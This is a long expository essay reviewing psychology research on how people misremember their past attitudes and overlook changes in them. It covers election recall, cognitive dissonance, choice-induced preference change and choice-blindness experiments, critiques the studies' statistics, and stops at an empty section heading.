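A study of the 2024 American presidential election, *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues, 2026), found errors in both directions. It surveyed 243 American adults a week before the vote and again a week after. Before the election, participants predicted, on scales from 1 to 7, who would win, how fair the election would be and how they would feel about the result. Afterwards, they gave their current views on some of these questions and then tried to recall their earlier answers.

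Supporters of Donald Trump, who won, misremembered their predictions in the usual direction, towards their present view. Their rating of the election's fairness rose by 2.14 points, and they remembered predicting an election 0.64 points fairer than they actually had, so memory hid about 30% of the change. Supporters of Kamala Harris thought the election was 0.63 points less fair than they had expected. According to the paper's abstract, they also remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, but its results show a shift of 0.18 points the other way, small enough to be chance. These figures give no sign that Harris supporters' memories shifted towards their present view.

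People's memories of who they had expected to win shifted away from the actual result. On a scale where 1 meant definitely Harris and 7 definitely Trump, the average forecast had been 4.03, almost exactly undecided. After Trump's victory, participants recalled an average of 3.60, as if they had leaned towards Harris. Fischhoff's experiments would suggest the opposite error, and anchoring on the known result would also have produced it. A wish to have been right does not easily explain the shift either, because Trump's supporters made the same error and so remembered a worse forecast than they had given.

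Harris voters also remembered their predictions of how they would feel about the result as about half a point more positive than they were. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research to test, that people were trying to make sense of their feelings. A disappointed voter might conclude that she must have been hopeful, while a delighted voter might conclude that he must have been worried.

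People may still work backwards from the present, as Ross proposed, but sometimes use their present mood as a clue that things have changed. This theory is difficult to refute because it can explain memories that move towards the present, by saying that people assumed stability, as well as memories that move away from it, by saying that people assumed change. To test it, researchers would have to find out what people believe about change before asking them to remember anything. Conway and Ross came closer to this by giving only some of their students a reason to expect improvement.

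The election study also concerns forecasts more than attitudes. A voter knows that the result has superseded her forecast, but when her opinion of a tax shifts, no similar event makes her aware of it. The participants' average recollection of whom they had wanted to win was almost exactly right, but hardly anyone's preference is likely to have changed in two weeks.

Libby and Eibach note in *Looking Back in Time* that religious converts and recovered addicts often say they used to be a different person. In one of their studies, twelve female students named the aspect of themselves that had changed most since high school and the aspect that had changed least, and recalled five high-school events connected with each. The students saw 60% of the events connected with the most changed aspect from the outside, as a bystander would have, compared with 33% of those connected with the least changed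 aspect. They also felt less as if they were reliving the events in the first group. The two sets of memories were about equally old, so age does not explain the difference. The sample was very small, but Libby and Eibach found the same pattern in later experiments.

The viewpoint can also affect how much people think they have changed. In *Here's Looking at Me* (2005), Libby, Eibach and the psychologist Thomas Gilovich told people which viewpoint to take when remembering an event. Picturing the event from the outside led people who were looking for signs of change to judge that they had changed more, and people who were looking for continuity to judge that they had changed less. It therefore strengthened whichever impression they were already inclined to form, much as Ross's theory would predict. Neither paper shows that a memory seen from the outside can alert people to a change they have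 missed. In the study of high-school memories, the students had chosen the changed aspect themselves, so they already knew about it.

### How stable do people think their attitudes are?

Assuming that one's attitudes are stable does little harm if they really are. Lowenthal and Loewenstein tested this assumption during the 1996 presidential campaign. In August they asked registered voters in Pennsylvania to rate, from 0 to 100, their support for a welfare reform, the importance of the environment as an issue, and the candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. The voters also estimated the chance that each rating would change by at least 10 points within two months. In October, 163 of them gave new ratings and said whether they thought their views had changed.

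| Subject | Expected no change | Did not change | Recalled no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 71% | 45% | 86% |
| The environment | 82% | 53% | 89% |
| Clinton | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| Dole | 68% | 53% | 75% |

People were, if anything, better at predicting changes in their own attitudes than at noticing them afterwards. On every subject, more people expected to stay the same than actually did, and even more believed afterwards that they had stayed the same. People who expected to change their rating of the environment were more likely to do so, although forecasts about welfare and Dole were no better than chance. What people remembered in October had no detectable relation to what had happened on any of the four subjects.

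Some of this gap arises because Lowenthal and Loewenstein counted any estimate below 50% as a prediction of no change. If every voter had estimated a 45% chance of changing, and 45% of them had then changed, the voters would have been accurate as a group, but the table would show that all of them expected to stay the same. In October, the researchers also asked voters only whether their views had changed, without mentioning 10 points, so someone who had moved from 95 to 85 could reasonably say no. And some of the movement must have been chance variation in how people used the scale.

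Even so, the ratings moved much further than in the illustration above. The average rating of Clinton barely changed, but the standard deviation of individual changes was almost 20 points, and for welfare reform it was about 34. With *t* at 20 and *s* still at 10, the weight on the present view should be only 0.2. The changes also did not follow a bell curve, since on most subjects about half the voters moved by less than 10 points, while 7% of all the answers moved by 50 or more. When most people hardly move and a few move a very long way, it makes sense to trust a memory more when it is far from one's present view, which the simple formula does not allow for.

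People also seem to be wrong about whose views will last. Klein and Stavrova (2023), in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, described people with either extreme or moderate opinions to 283 participants, who thought those with extreme opinions were less likely to change them. But among 4,668 Americans interviewed three times, two years apart, people who started at the extremes changed more than moderates on five of eight issues and were clearly more stable only on gay and lesbian rights. In a Dutch survey of 11,570 people that ran for up to 13 years, people at the extremes changed more on nine of ten issues, all except euthanasia. They mostly drifted towards the middle, while moderates barely moved.

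Regression to the mean could account for part of this. Klein and Stavrova argue against that explanation by showing that opinions on related issues tended to change together, which random errors in separate answers would not cause. This is good evidence that some of the change was real, but it does not show how much of the extra movement at the extremes was real, because a real trend and regression to the mean can occur together. The Dutch survey is more convincing than the American one because a single careless reply matters less across thirteen rounds of answers.

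If extreme views are less stable than moderate ones over a decade, people who hold them may be especially likely to overlook a change, because they could take the strength of their present view as a sign that they have always held it. Over two months, the Pennsylvania voters with extreme ratings changed least, but they were also the most prone to underestimate how likely they were to change. Klein and Stavrova think earlier studies found extreme views to be more stable because those studies lasted only weeks.

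People underestimate change even where they have no opinion to defend. Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, told people that they would study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a test. They predicted that extra study would help little or not at all, but it helped a great deal. People have no obvious motive for wanting not to learn, so the result suggests that they tend to expect their minds to stay the same even when change would be welcome.

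The best-known research on how much people expect to change covers their values. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past decade or how much they expected to change in the next. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. This held for their personalities, their tastes and the importance they gave to basic values such as achievement.

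But people who expect their values to change may still give a forecast that matches the present. Participants in the study of values filled in a questionnaire as they thought they would answer it in ten years. A woman who is sure that her priorities will change, but doesn't know in which direction, can do no better than give her present answers. Lowenthal and Loewenstein avoided this problem by asking how likely a change in either direction was.

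The comparison also depends on what the older participants remembered. If they exaggerated their past changes, as Conway and Ross's students did, the younger ones may have forecast better than they seemed to. If the older participants showed consistency bias instead, they had changed more than they reported, and the forecasts were worse than they seemed. To find out which, researchers would need to record people's values and forecasts, then measure the same people's values ten years later.

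## Does bringing attitudes into line with conduct erase the old attitude?

People can change an attitude because of something they did, even if nobody tried to persuade them. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but agrees to write an essay in favour of them tends to oppose them slightly less afterwards. Leon Festinger offered an explanation in 1957 with his theory of cognitive dissonance. The student knows that she opposes the increase and that she has just argued for it, which makes her uncomfortable. She can't take back the essay, but she can ease the discomfort by softening her opinion, which psychologists call dissonance reduction.

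The theory predicts more change when the student has little outside reason to write. If she is paid a lot, the money explains her behaviour and she has less need to change her mind. Early experiments therefore compared small payments with large ones. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) explains that later experiments usually varied how free people felt to refuse. The experimenter tells one group to write the essay and reminds the other that they don't have to. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students opposed to a campus alcohol ban wrote in favour of it, and those who had been free to refuse changed their attitudes much more.

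Daryl Bem proposed a rival explanation, self-perception theory, in the 1960s. He argued that people often don't have a clear inner sense of what they think, so they infer it from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. A student who sees that she has freely written an essay arguing for higher fees concludes that she can't be strongly against them. On this account she feels no conflict. Payment matters because an observer who knew she had been well paid would learn little about her opinions from the essay.

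In Festinger's theory, the old attitude has to be present in some form, or the essay would not conflict with anything. But in Bem's, the student may have no clear sense of her old attitude by the time somebody asks what she thinks.

### Bem and McConnell's experiment

Bem and McConnell tested this in 1970 by having students write an essay against their own view. Afterward, some students gave their current opinion, as in the usual experiment, while others tried to recall the opinion they had given in an earlier session. The recalled opinions matched those that writing such an essay normally produces.

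If the recollections did match the new opinion, the hidden share of the change was about 100%, compared with roughly two thirds among the students who read a text about spanking. But the experiment was small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists it as having 48 participants in three conditions, or about 16 in each. With groups that small, failing to find a difference between recalled and present opinions is weak evidence that there was none. Some of the students may have kept a partial memory of their old opinion.

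The result fits Bem's theory well, but it doesn't refute Festinger's. The students tried to recall their old attitudes after they had finished writing, but any conflict would have arisen earlier, when they agreed to write or while they wrote. They could have felt uncomfortable, softened their opinion and only then forgotten the old one. Dissonance might even have given them a reason to misremember, since believing that they had always half agreed with the essay would have eased their discomfort. People also forget their old attitudes after reading a text or losing an argument, so forgetting doesn't show that the students inferred their new attitude from their behaviour.

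Bem and McConnell did not think experiments like theirs could decide between the theories. They wrote that the choice came down to "loyalty or aesthetics".

### Reminding people of the old attitude

Other psychologists still hoped to settle the question by reminding some people of their old attitude and seeing whether they changed more or less than people who weren't reminded. In two experiments in the early 1970s, students argued against student control of the university curriculum. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen asked some of them to spend a few minutes organising their thoughts on the issue before learning which side to take, and these students did not change their attitudes. Michael Ross, who later proposed the theory of stability, and Ronald Shulman waited until the students had finished writing, then reminded some of them of the attitude they had stated a week before. Those students did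 change their attitudes.

Each pair of researchers thought their result favoured one of the theories. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, replied that either theory could explain either result. In dissonance theory, reminding people of their old attitude might sharpen the conflict and so produce more dissonance reduction, or it might strengthen their commitment to the attitude and make it harder to change. In Bem's theory, a reminder might give people a clearer inner sense of what they think, so that they have less need to infer it, or it might make the essay look like stronger evidence of a change of mind. Greenwald gives the example of a priest known for opposing abortion who carries a placard supporting it at a demonstration. An observer might well think the priest held stronger views than the other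 demonstrators.

Greenwald was writing only about what people report thinking, and allowed that physical signs of discomfort might provide a test of dissonance theory. For unnoticed change, whether the old attitude can still be found matters more than which theory is right.

Wixon and Laird (1976), in *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm*, suggested that the two experiments disagreed because they reminded people of their old attitudes at different times. In their experiment with 45 students, attitudes changed when the reminder came after students had drawn a conclusion about their present attitude, but not when it came before. If this is right, remembering an old attitude early enough can prevent a change, but a person who has already settled on a new attitude may keep it even after learning what they used to think, so the new attitude doesn't depend on forgetting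 the old one. Because the students were reminded, the experiment doesn't show that they could have remembered their old attitudes on their own.

The old attitude can also affect the new one even when people aren't reminded of it. Woodyard, in *Self-perception, dissonance, and premanipulation attitudes*, chose students for an essay experiment by how extreme their views were. Those who had started with extreme attitudes still differed afterwards from those who had started neutral. If the students had worked out their attitudes from the essay alone, their starting attitudes should have made no difference. "Erased" is therefore probably too strong, since an old attitude may still influence what people think now even when they can't say what it was.

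### How firm is the effect?

Vaidis and colleagues repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories asked about raising tuition fees. They recorded the students' attitudes on a scale from 1 to 9, usually about two weeks beforehand, and gave them up to five minutes to write their arguments. A third group wrote about other policies the university should look into. After exclusions, about 2,700 students had given their attitude both before and after writing.

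| What the students did | Attitude before | Average change | How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded that they could refuse | 1.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to do so | 1.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded that they could refuse | 1.62 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Whether students were free to refuse made almost no difference, but those who argued for the policy moved about half a point further than those who wrote about something else. Dividing the difference between groups by the spread of individual scores, the usual measure, gives a small effect of about 0.3. In Croyle and Cooper's experiment, which had only ten students in each group, the corresponding effect of choice was 2.4. Even the students who wrote about other policies became less opposed. Some of this is probably regression to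 the mean, since most had started near the bottom of the scale and could hardly move down. Without this third group for comparison, the essay's effect would have appeared twice as large as it was.

Critics of the replication objected that students who had been told to write still felt fairly free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, against 6.50 for those reminded that they could decline. Sleegers and colleagues, several of whom worked on the replication, accept that the figure is high. But they found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer and the researchers still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. They also examined 104 earlier studies of this kind and found that the median study had 13.5 people per group and that none had a plan registered in advance. A study would need about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of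 detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology.

The replication leaves it unclear why writing the essay changed attitudes. Students who argued for raising fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, which Festinger would expect and Bem's theory doesn't explain. But among those who argued for it after a reminder that they could refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favourable. This counts against the idea that discomfort drives the change, although students who strongly opposed the policy may have both felt worse and been harder to persuade. A simpler possibility is that the students persuaded themselves, because they had spent several minutes thinking only of reasons to raise fees.

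Vaidis and colleagues did not ask the students to recall their original answers. There is now good evidence that arguing against one's own view changes it slightly, but the evidence that people then misremember the old view still comes from much smaller studies.

### Do people come to prefer what they chose?

Other research looks at attitudes after a choice. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household appliances, then let each woman choose between two she had rated about equally. When they rated the appliances again, they liked the chosen one more than before and the rejected one less. For half a century psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something changes how much people like it.

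In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the same pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a mixer at 5 but likes the toaster a little more. Her ratings don't show this because people don't use rating scales with perfect precision. She will probably choose the toaster, and she will probably rate it higher when she rates the two again. She preferred the toaster all along, even though the new ratings make it look as if the choice changed her mind.

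A simple model shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose the real differences in liking between pairs of items have a standard deviation of *d*, and the random errors in the rated differences have a standard deviation of *e*. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero. If a person rates two items equally and then always chooses the one they really prefer, the average gap between them in the second ratings is:

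apparent change = 0.8 × *d* × *e* ÷ √(*d*² + *e*²)

If *d* is 2 points and *e* is 1.5, the gap is 0.8 × 3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.96 points, although nothing has changed. The gap disappears if the ratings contain no error or if people choose at random.

Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. The items they later chose still rose between the two ratings and the others fell, even though the choice came too late to affect either rating. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the shift was no smaller than when people chose after the first rating and before the second.

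Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the mathematical proof behind the objection does not hold in general. The practical warning still applies, because *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the dispute, confirms with simulations that random error can produce the pattern and cites three experiments in which it did.

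Researchers then designed experiments in which the choice could not reveal an existing preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice, in which they believed they were choosing between destinations but could not follow their preferences. Their ratings still shifted in favour of what they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer made the decision for them. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of studies that avoid the statistical problem, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also conclude that the effect is real. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no sign of it in a large preregistered experiment with lotteries for real money. Choosing may have less effect when people know exactly what they stand to win. The older studies' results could still be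 partly or wholly statistical, even if the better studies are right.

### Changes without memory of the choice

That caution applies to an experiment that seems to show people changing their preferences without remembering why. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, 2001) tested 12 patients with amnesia, who could form few or no new conscious memories, and 12 people of similar age without it. Everyone ranked 15 art prints and then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained those ranked 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of another task, they ranked all the prints again.

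The gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 ranks among the patients with amnesia and 1.98 among the people without it. When people without amnesia correctly recognised a print from the choice, they could say whether they had chosen or rejected it 91% of the time. For the patients, the figure was 44%, about the same as guessing. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour without remembering the behaviour.

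But the same results could have appeared if no one's preferences had changed. A patient who preferred one pair all along would tend to choose it and then rank it higher the second time, whether or not they remembered choosing. The illusion Chen and Risen described should therefore be about as large in patients as in anyone else. The researchers also had people re-rank a second set of prints without choosing between them, and found almost no change. This controls for any general drift in ranks but doesn't answer the objection, because only a choice gives extra information about which prints a person really preferred.

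Later studies disagree about whether preference changes depend on remembering the choice. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* used controls for the statistical problem and found that preference changes were linked to people's memory of their choices. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, reports lasting changes that it calls implicit, meaning they did not depend on conscious memory. People may change without remembering the choice responsible, but the patients with amnesia are not good evidence for this.

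### False reports about one's own behaviour

People may also change their attitudes to fit something they never did. In *Maintenance and Decay of Past Behavior Influences*, Albarracín and McNatt (2005) told students that a computer would flash statements about university policies too quickly to read, and that they should answer yes or no by intuition. The computer then displayed each student's supposed vote on compulsory comprehensive exams, which was randomly set to support for half of them and opposition for the other half.

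Students who believed they had supported the exams rated them at 5.54 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.05 for those who believed they had opposed them. The students had not written an essay or made a real choice, so they could not have persuaded themselves by doing either. This fits Bem's idea that people treat their behaviour as evidence about their attitudes. Albarracín and McNatt acknowledge that some students may just have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

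The effect could last at least two weeks. Students who were told they had supported the exams rated them at 5.79 on the first day and 5.81 two weeks later. Another group received the same report but also had to consider possible good and bad consequences of the exams, such as more stress and better-paid jobs. Their average fell from 5.28 to 4.31, close to that of students who had received no report. Thinking about both sides seems to have undone the change. None of the students had stated their attitude before the false report, so the experiment can't show whether they noticed it change. Researchers have come closer to testing this by switching people's answers to a survey and asking them to explain the result.

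Changes after a real choice may last much longer. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people chose between similar holiday destinations and still rated the ones they had chosen more highly about three years later. This happened only when they had chosen for themselves, not when a computer had told them what to choose. That comparison alone doesn't answer Chen and Risen's objection, because a computer's pick doesn't reflect what a person already liked. But the researchers reported that existing preferences could not account for the change.

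### Changing without a persuader

The pupils who changed their minds about bussing had met somebody who argued with them, but people who change because of their own behaviour may have no such person to remember. A press officer might join a mining company with some doubts about a planned mine and spend three years writing statements in favour of it. If she comes to support the mine, she can truthfully say that nobody talked her into it, because she thought of the arguments herself, and she may take this as a sign that her opinion hasn't changed. Someone who regularly sends messages drafted by an AI assistant could be in a similar position, even if they hardly think of sending them as arguing for anything.

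Five minutes of writing moved the students in the replication by only half a point, and it is unclear whether years of such work would have a larger effect or whether people would soon stop changing. If the press officer's attitude did change, her old statements would not help her notice, because they would show three years of steady support for the mine, including the months when she privately had doubts.

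## Will people defend an opinion they never gave?

Albarracín and McNatt gave students a report of votes they had never cast, so the students had no earlier answer to compare it with. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden instead let people make a choice or state an opinion, secretly switched it for the opposite one, and asked them to explain the replacement. Many people did not notice the switch, a failure the group calls choice blindness.

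In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Three times with each person, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

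Participants pointed out only 13% of these switches at the time. Even those who saw dissimilar faces and had unlimited time caught no more than 27%. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and let anyone who had become suspicious pick out the photographs they thought were wrong. Counting these late detections raised the overall detection rate to 26%. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a trick if somebody tried it on them.

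Some people explained the switched choice by citing features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Sincerely giving reasons that cannot have been the real ones is called confabulation. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people often confabulate about their real choices too. The similarity is weak evidence of this, because people can sound equally sure of a true reason and a false one.

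### From faces to moral and political opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, and critics suggested that moral convictions would be harder to switch. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated positions on current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were printed on a lightly glued slip that came off when participants folded the page behind the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding the surveillance now appeared to agree just as strongly with permitting it.

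Participants read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explained their ratings. The researchers counted a switch as detected if the person corrected the answer, thought they must have misread the question, or said after learning about the trick that something had felt wrong. Even by this generous standard, participants detected only 47% of the switches, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of at least one of their original opinions.

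In a later experiment described in *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020), a woman rated her agreement with bringing back a wealth tax at 93 out of 100, and the researchers changed her rating to 15. She explained that people who earn more have often studied and invested a lot to get there, and that it would be wrong to punish them for it.

### Voters in a Swedish election

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried a similar trick on voters in Malmö and Lund shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. Participants marked their voting intention on a line from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one. They then rated twelve statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol tax. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second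 set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over the original. This reversed an average of 6.8 answers per person.

The experimenter asked each participant to explain roughly four of the altered answers, and participants corrected no more than 22% of these. The experimenter then counted in front of them how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their voting intention or, if they had been undecided, their original answers. All of these people accepted the score as their own. Hall and colleagues point out that this follows almost automatically once someone has accepted the individual answers, because the score is a count of those answers.

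When participants marked their voting intention again, they had moved an average of 15.9 points out of 100 towards the false score. A comparison group of 47 people with unaltered forms moved 1.7 points towards their real score. Hall and colleagues conclude that as many as 48% were open to changing coalition, whereas polls suggested that about 10% of voters were. The 48% combines several groups:

| Voting intention before and after | Share of participants |
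|---|---|
| From one coalition to the other | 10% |
| From a coalition to undecided | 19% |
| From undecided to a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

The people in the last row did not change. The last two rows together show that 18% of the sample had been undecided from the start, a larger share than in the polls. Only 10% moved from one coalition to the other.

Even those people had only marked a line on a form, minutes after seeing a surprising score and in front of the researcher who had just added it up. Because an election was approaching, the researchers had to explain the trick before anyone left, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the new intentions would have lasted until polling day. About half of the people whose intention did not change said that they identified with a coalition or had voted for it before. Some of the people whose intention did change might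 have remembered the same loyalties or past votes in the voting booth.

### Does the new opinion last?

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts by waiting a week before telling people about the trick (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). Their two experiments had 140 and 232 participants, mostly in their early twenties. Participants used a tablet to rate twelve policy proposals from 0 to 100, such as moving control of schools from local councils to the state. The tablet then showed them four of their answers again, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to read out and confirm these answers, while the others also had to give reasons. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and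 again after about a week.

Participants accepted 52% of the switched answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how far their later answers moved from the original answer towards the false one, according to a statistical model of both experiments combined.

| What people did with the switched answer | Points moved a few minutes later | Points moved a week later |
|---|---|---|
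| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted it and only confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected it, having been asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected it, having been asked only to confirm | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the false side of the midpoint, while 12% and 17% of the answers the tablet had not changed had crossed the midpoint. The effect on opinions of faces seems not to last as long. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people came to prefer the switched face, but according to Strandberg and colleagues this preference had disappeared a week later.

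The accepted and corrected answers in the table are not directly comparable, because participants decided which switches to accept. In the first experiment, they had been less confident of the answers they let pass (56 out of 100) than of those they corrected (70). It is fairer to compare all the switched answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones, since the switched answers were selected at random. On this comparison, switching moved answers by 12.8 and 12.1 points within minutes, and by 4.6 and 7.3 points after a week. If the corrected answers did not move at all, the accepted ones must have moved by about 9 and 15 points after a week, which is less than the table suggests but still a substantial change from a few minutes with a tablet.

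Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons for a false answer increases the change in attitude. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the switches, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second, so they may have cared less about the answers they still accepted. Across all switched answers, asking for reasons increased the attitude change by only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not change their attitudes significantly more. Giving reasons may well strengthen a new opinion, as it seemed to when students wrote essays against their own views, but these experiments are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

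### Who notices the switch?

People are more likely to notice a switch if their original answer was extreme, but even then they often miss it. In the 2012 study of moral opinions, participants missed 31% of the switches to answers at the ends of the scale, where complete agreement had become complete disagreement. In the 2018 experiments, people also noticed more switches when they had been confident in their answers. The second experiment included three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and people who solved more of them corrected more switches.

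Interest in politics does little to help people notice switched answers. In the 2012 study, politically active people were better at noticing reversals of current controversies than reversals of general principles, but political engagement made no detectable difference in the election study or the 2018 study. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested more possible predictors on 118 people, who corrected 58% of the switches. These included how important each issue was to the person, how committed they were to their answer, political interest, enjoyment of difficult thinking and the wish to be consistent. Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted who would correct a switch, though the sample may have been too small to detect weaker effects.

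People who care most about being consistent did not accept more false answers than others did. This is evidence against the explanation that people accept these answers to avoid looking inconsistent.

How often people notice a switch also depends on what they are choosing. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that the young participants were no better at noticing when the choice was more relevant to them. But in another study that Strandberg describes, children noticed 80% of the switches when choosing between brands of chocolate.

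### Trusting the form, or keeping quiet

Someone who finds an unexpected answer on a form has to decide whether to trust the form or their memory. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Lund group asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on leadership qualities such as trustworthiness, then secretly moved their strongest ratings towards the middle. People corrected 12% of the changes on a paper form but 41% on a website. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) suggests that people know websites can malfunction but have never seen a pen mark move by itself. If they found several unexpected marks on paper, they would have to conclude either that these were their views or that they had made several large mistakes. The two versions also differed in their instructions and in the number of changes, so the medium may not fully explain the difference.

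*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of trust more directly. In the experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which sometimes showed them the wrong face as their choice. Partway through, two of the three groups saw a fake error message, which an actor playing the experimenter fixed either competently or ineptly. On the next switch, 44% of those who had seen the inept experimenter reported it, compared with 11% of those who had seen the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last switch, the differences were no longer statistically significant. With only about 25 people in each group, this experiment would be weak evidence on its own, but two others also found that people reported more switches when the researchers seemed unreliable.

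Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in which the detection rate rose from 33% to 80% when people had an interview designed to draw out how they had made their choice. This suggests that people often keep some memory of their original choice but do not use it unless prompted.

Others may notice the switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this in two experiments with 64 people by measuring their pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Participants chose between photographs on a screen, and the computer sometimes showed them the picture they had rejected. Their pupils widened more when this happened, whether or not they reported a switch, and they later identified switches they had not mentioned at the time. The paper concludes that people are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier studies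 suggested.

This seriously challenges the low detection rates in the face experiments, but neither measure is perfect. A pupil can react to something a person isn't aware of, and people who have just learned about a trick may be tempted to claim they saw it. Silent noticing also explains the lasting shifts in political opinion less well. People who openly corrected a switched answer hardly changed their opinions, so those who noticed but kept quiet might be expected to do the same, unless they wanted their later answers to match what they had said aloud.

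### Was there an opinion to lose?

Perhaps many participants had no opinion and made up an answer because the form asked for one. A person who has never thought about who should run Sweden's schools loses no real opinion when a tablet reverses their answer. Philip Converse, whose work on unstable survey answers began this debate, called such answers nonattitudes. He found that Americans' answers about the government's role in housing and electricity correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have weakened. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and that everyone else was answering more or less at random.

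The psychologist Norbert Schwarz explains unstable answers differently. In his account, people construct an attitude when asked for it, using whatever comes to mind at that moment. They give the same answer twice if the same considerations occur to them both times, and a different one if an earlier question or a passing mood brings up others. On this account, a form that appears to record their own opinion would strongly influence their answer.

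The untouched answers in the 2018 experiments offer a rough test of Converse's idea. Random answers should cross the midpoint about half the time, but after a week only 12% of the untouched answers in the first experiment and 17% in the second had crossed it. Even if every crossing came from a random answer, random answers would make up only about 24% and 34% of the total. Participants accepted about half of the switches, so nonattitudes could explain many of the acceptances but not all. These estimates of random answers would be too low, however, if people remembered an arbitrary answer and repeated it a week later.

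Hall and colleagues (2012) object that if a reversible opinion isn't a real one, half of the Swedish population would have no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That would be unwelcome, but it could still be true. Their better argument is that the answers people failed to defend were fairly strong, on average more than two points from the middle of a nine-point scale. Even this isn't decisive, since people can circle a high number without having thought much about the question.

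The shifts lasted a week, but that doesn't settle whether people changed an existing opinion either. Someone with no view on school control might form her first opinion on it while explaining an answer she never gave, and still hold that opinion a week later. The lasting shifts do show that some people were doing more than briefly agreeing, out of politeness, with the answer on the tablet.

Schwarz's account fits the results better than Converse's. It allows untouched answers to be stable, because people usually think of the same considerations each time, but a false record can still change the answer. It would also explain why between a third and a half of the shift in accepted answers faded within a week, if people gradually forgot the false answer and returned to their usual considerations. On this account, even people who never stored an opinion tend to arrive at the same answer each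 time, and they can lose that tendency.

### Accepting a false record without changing one's view

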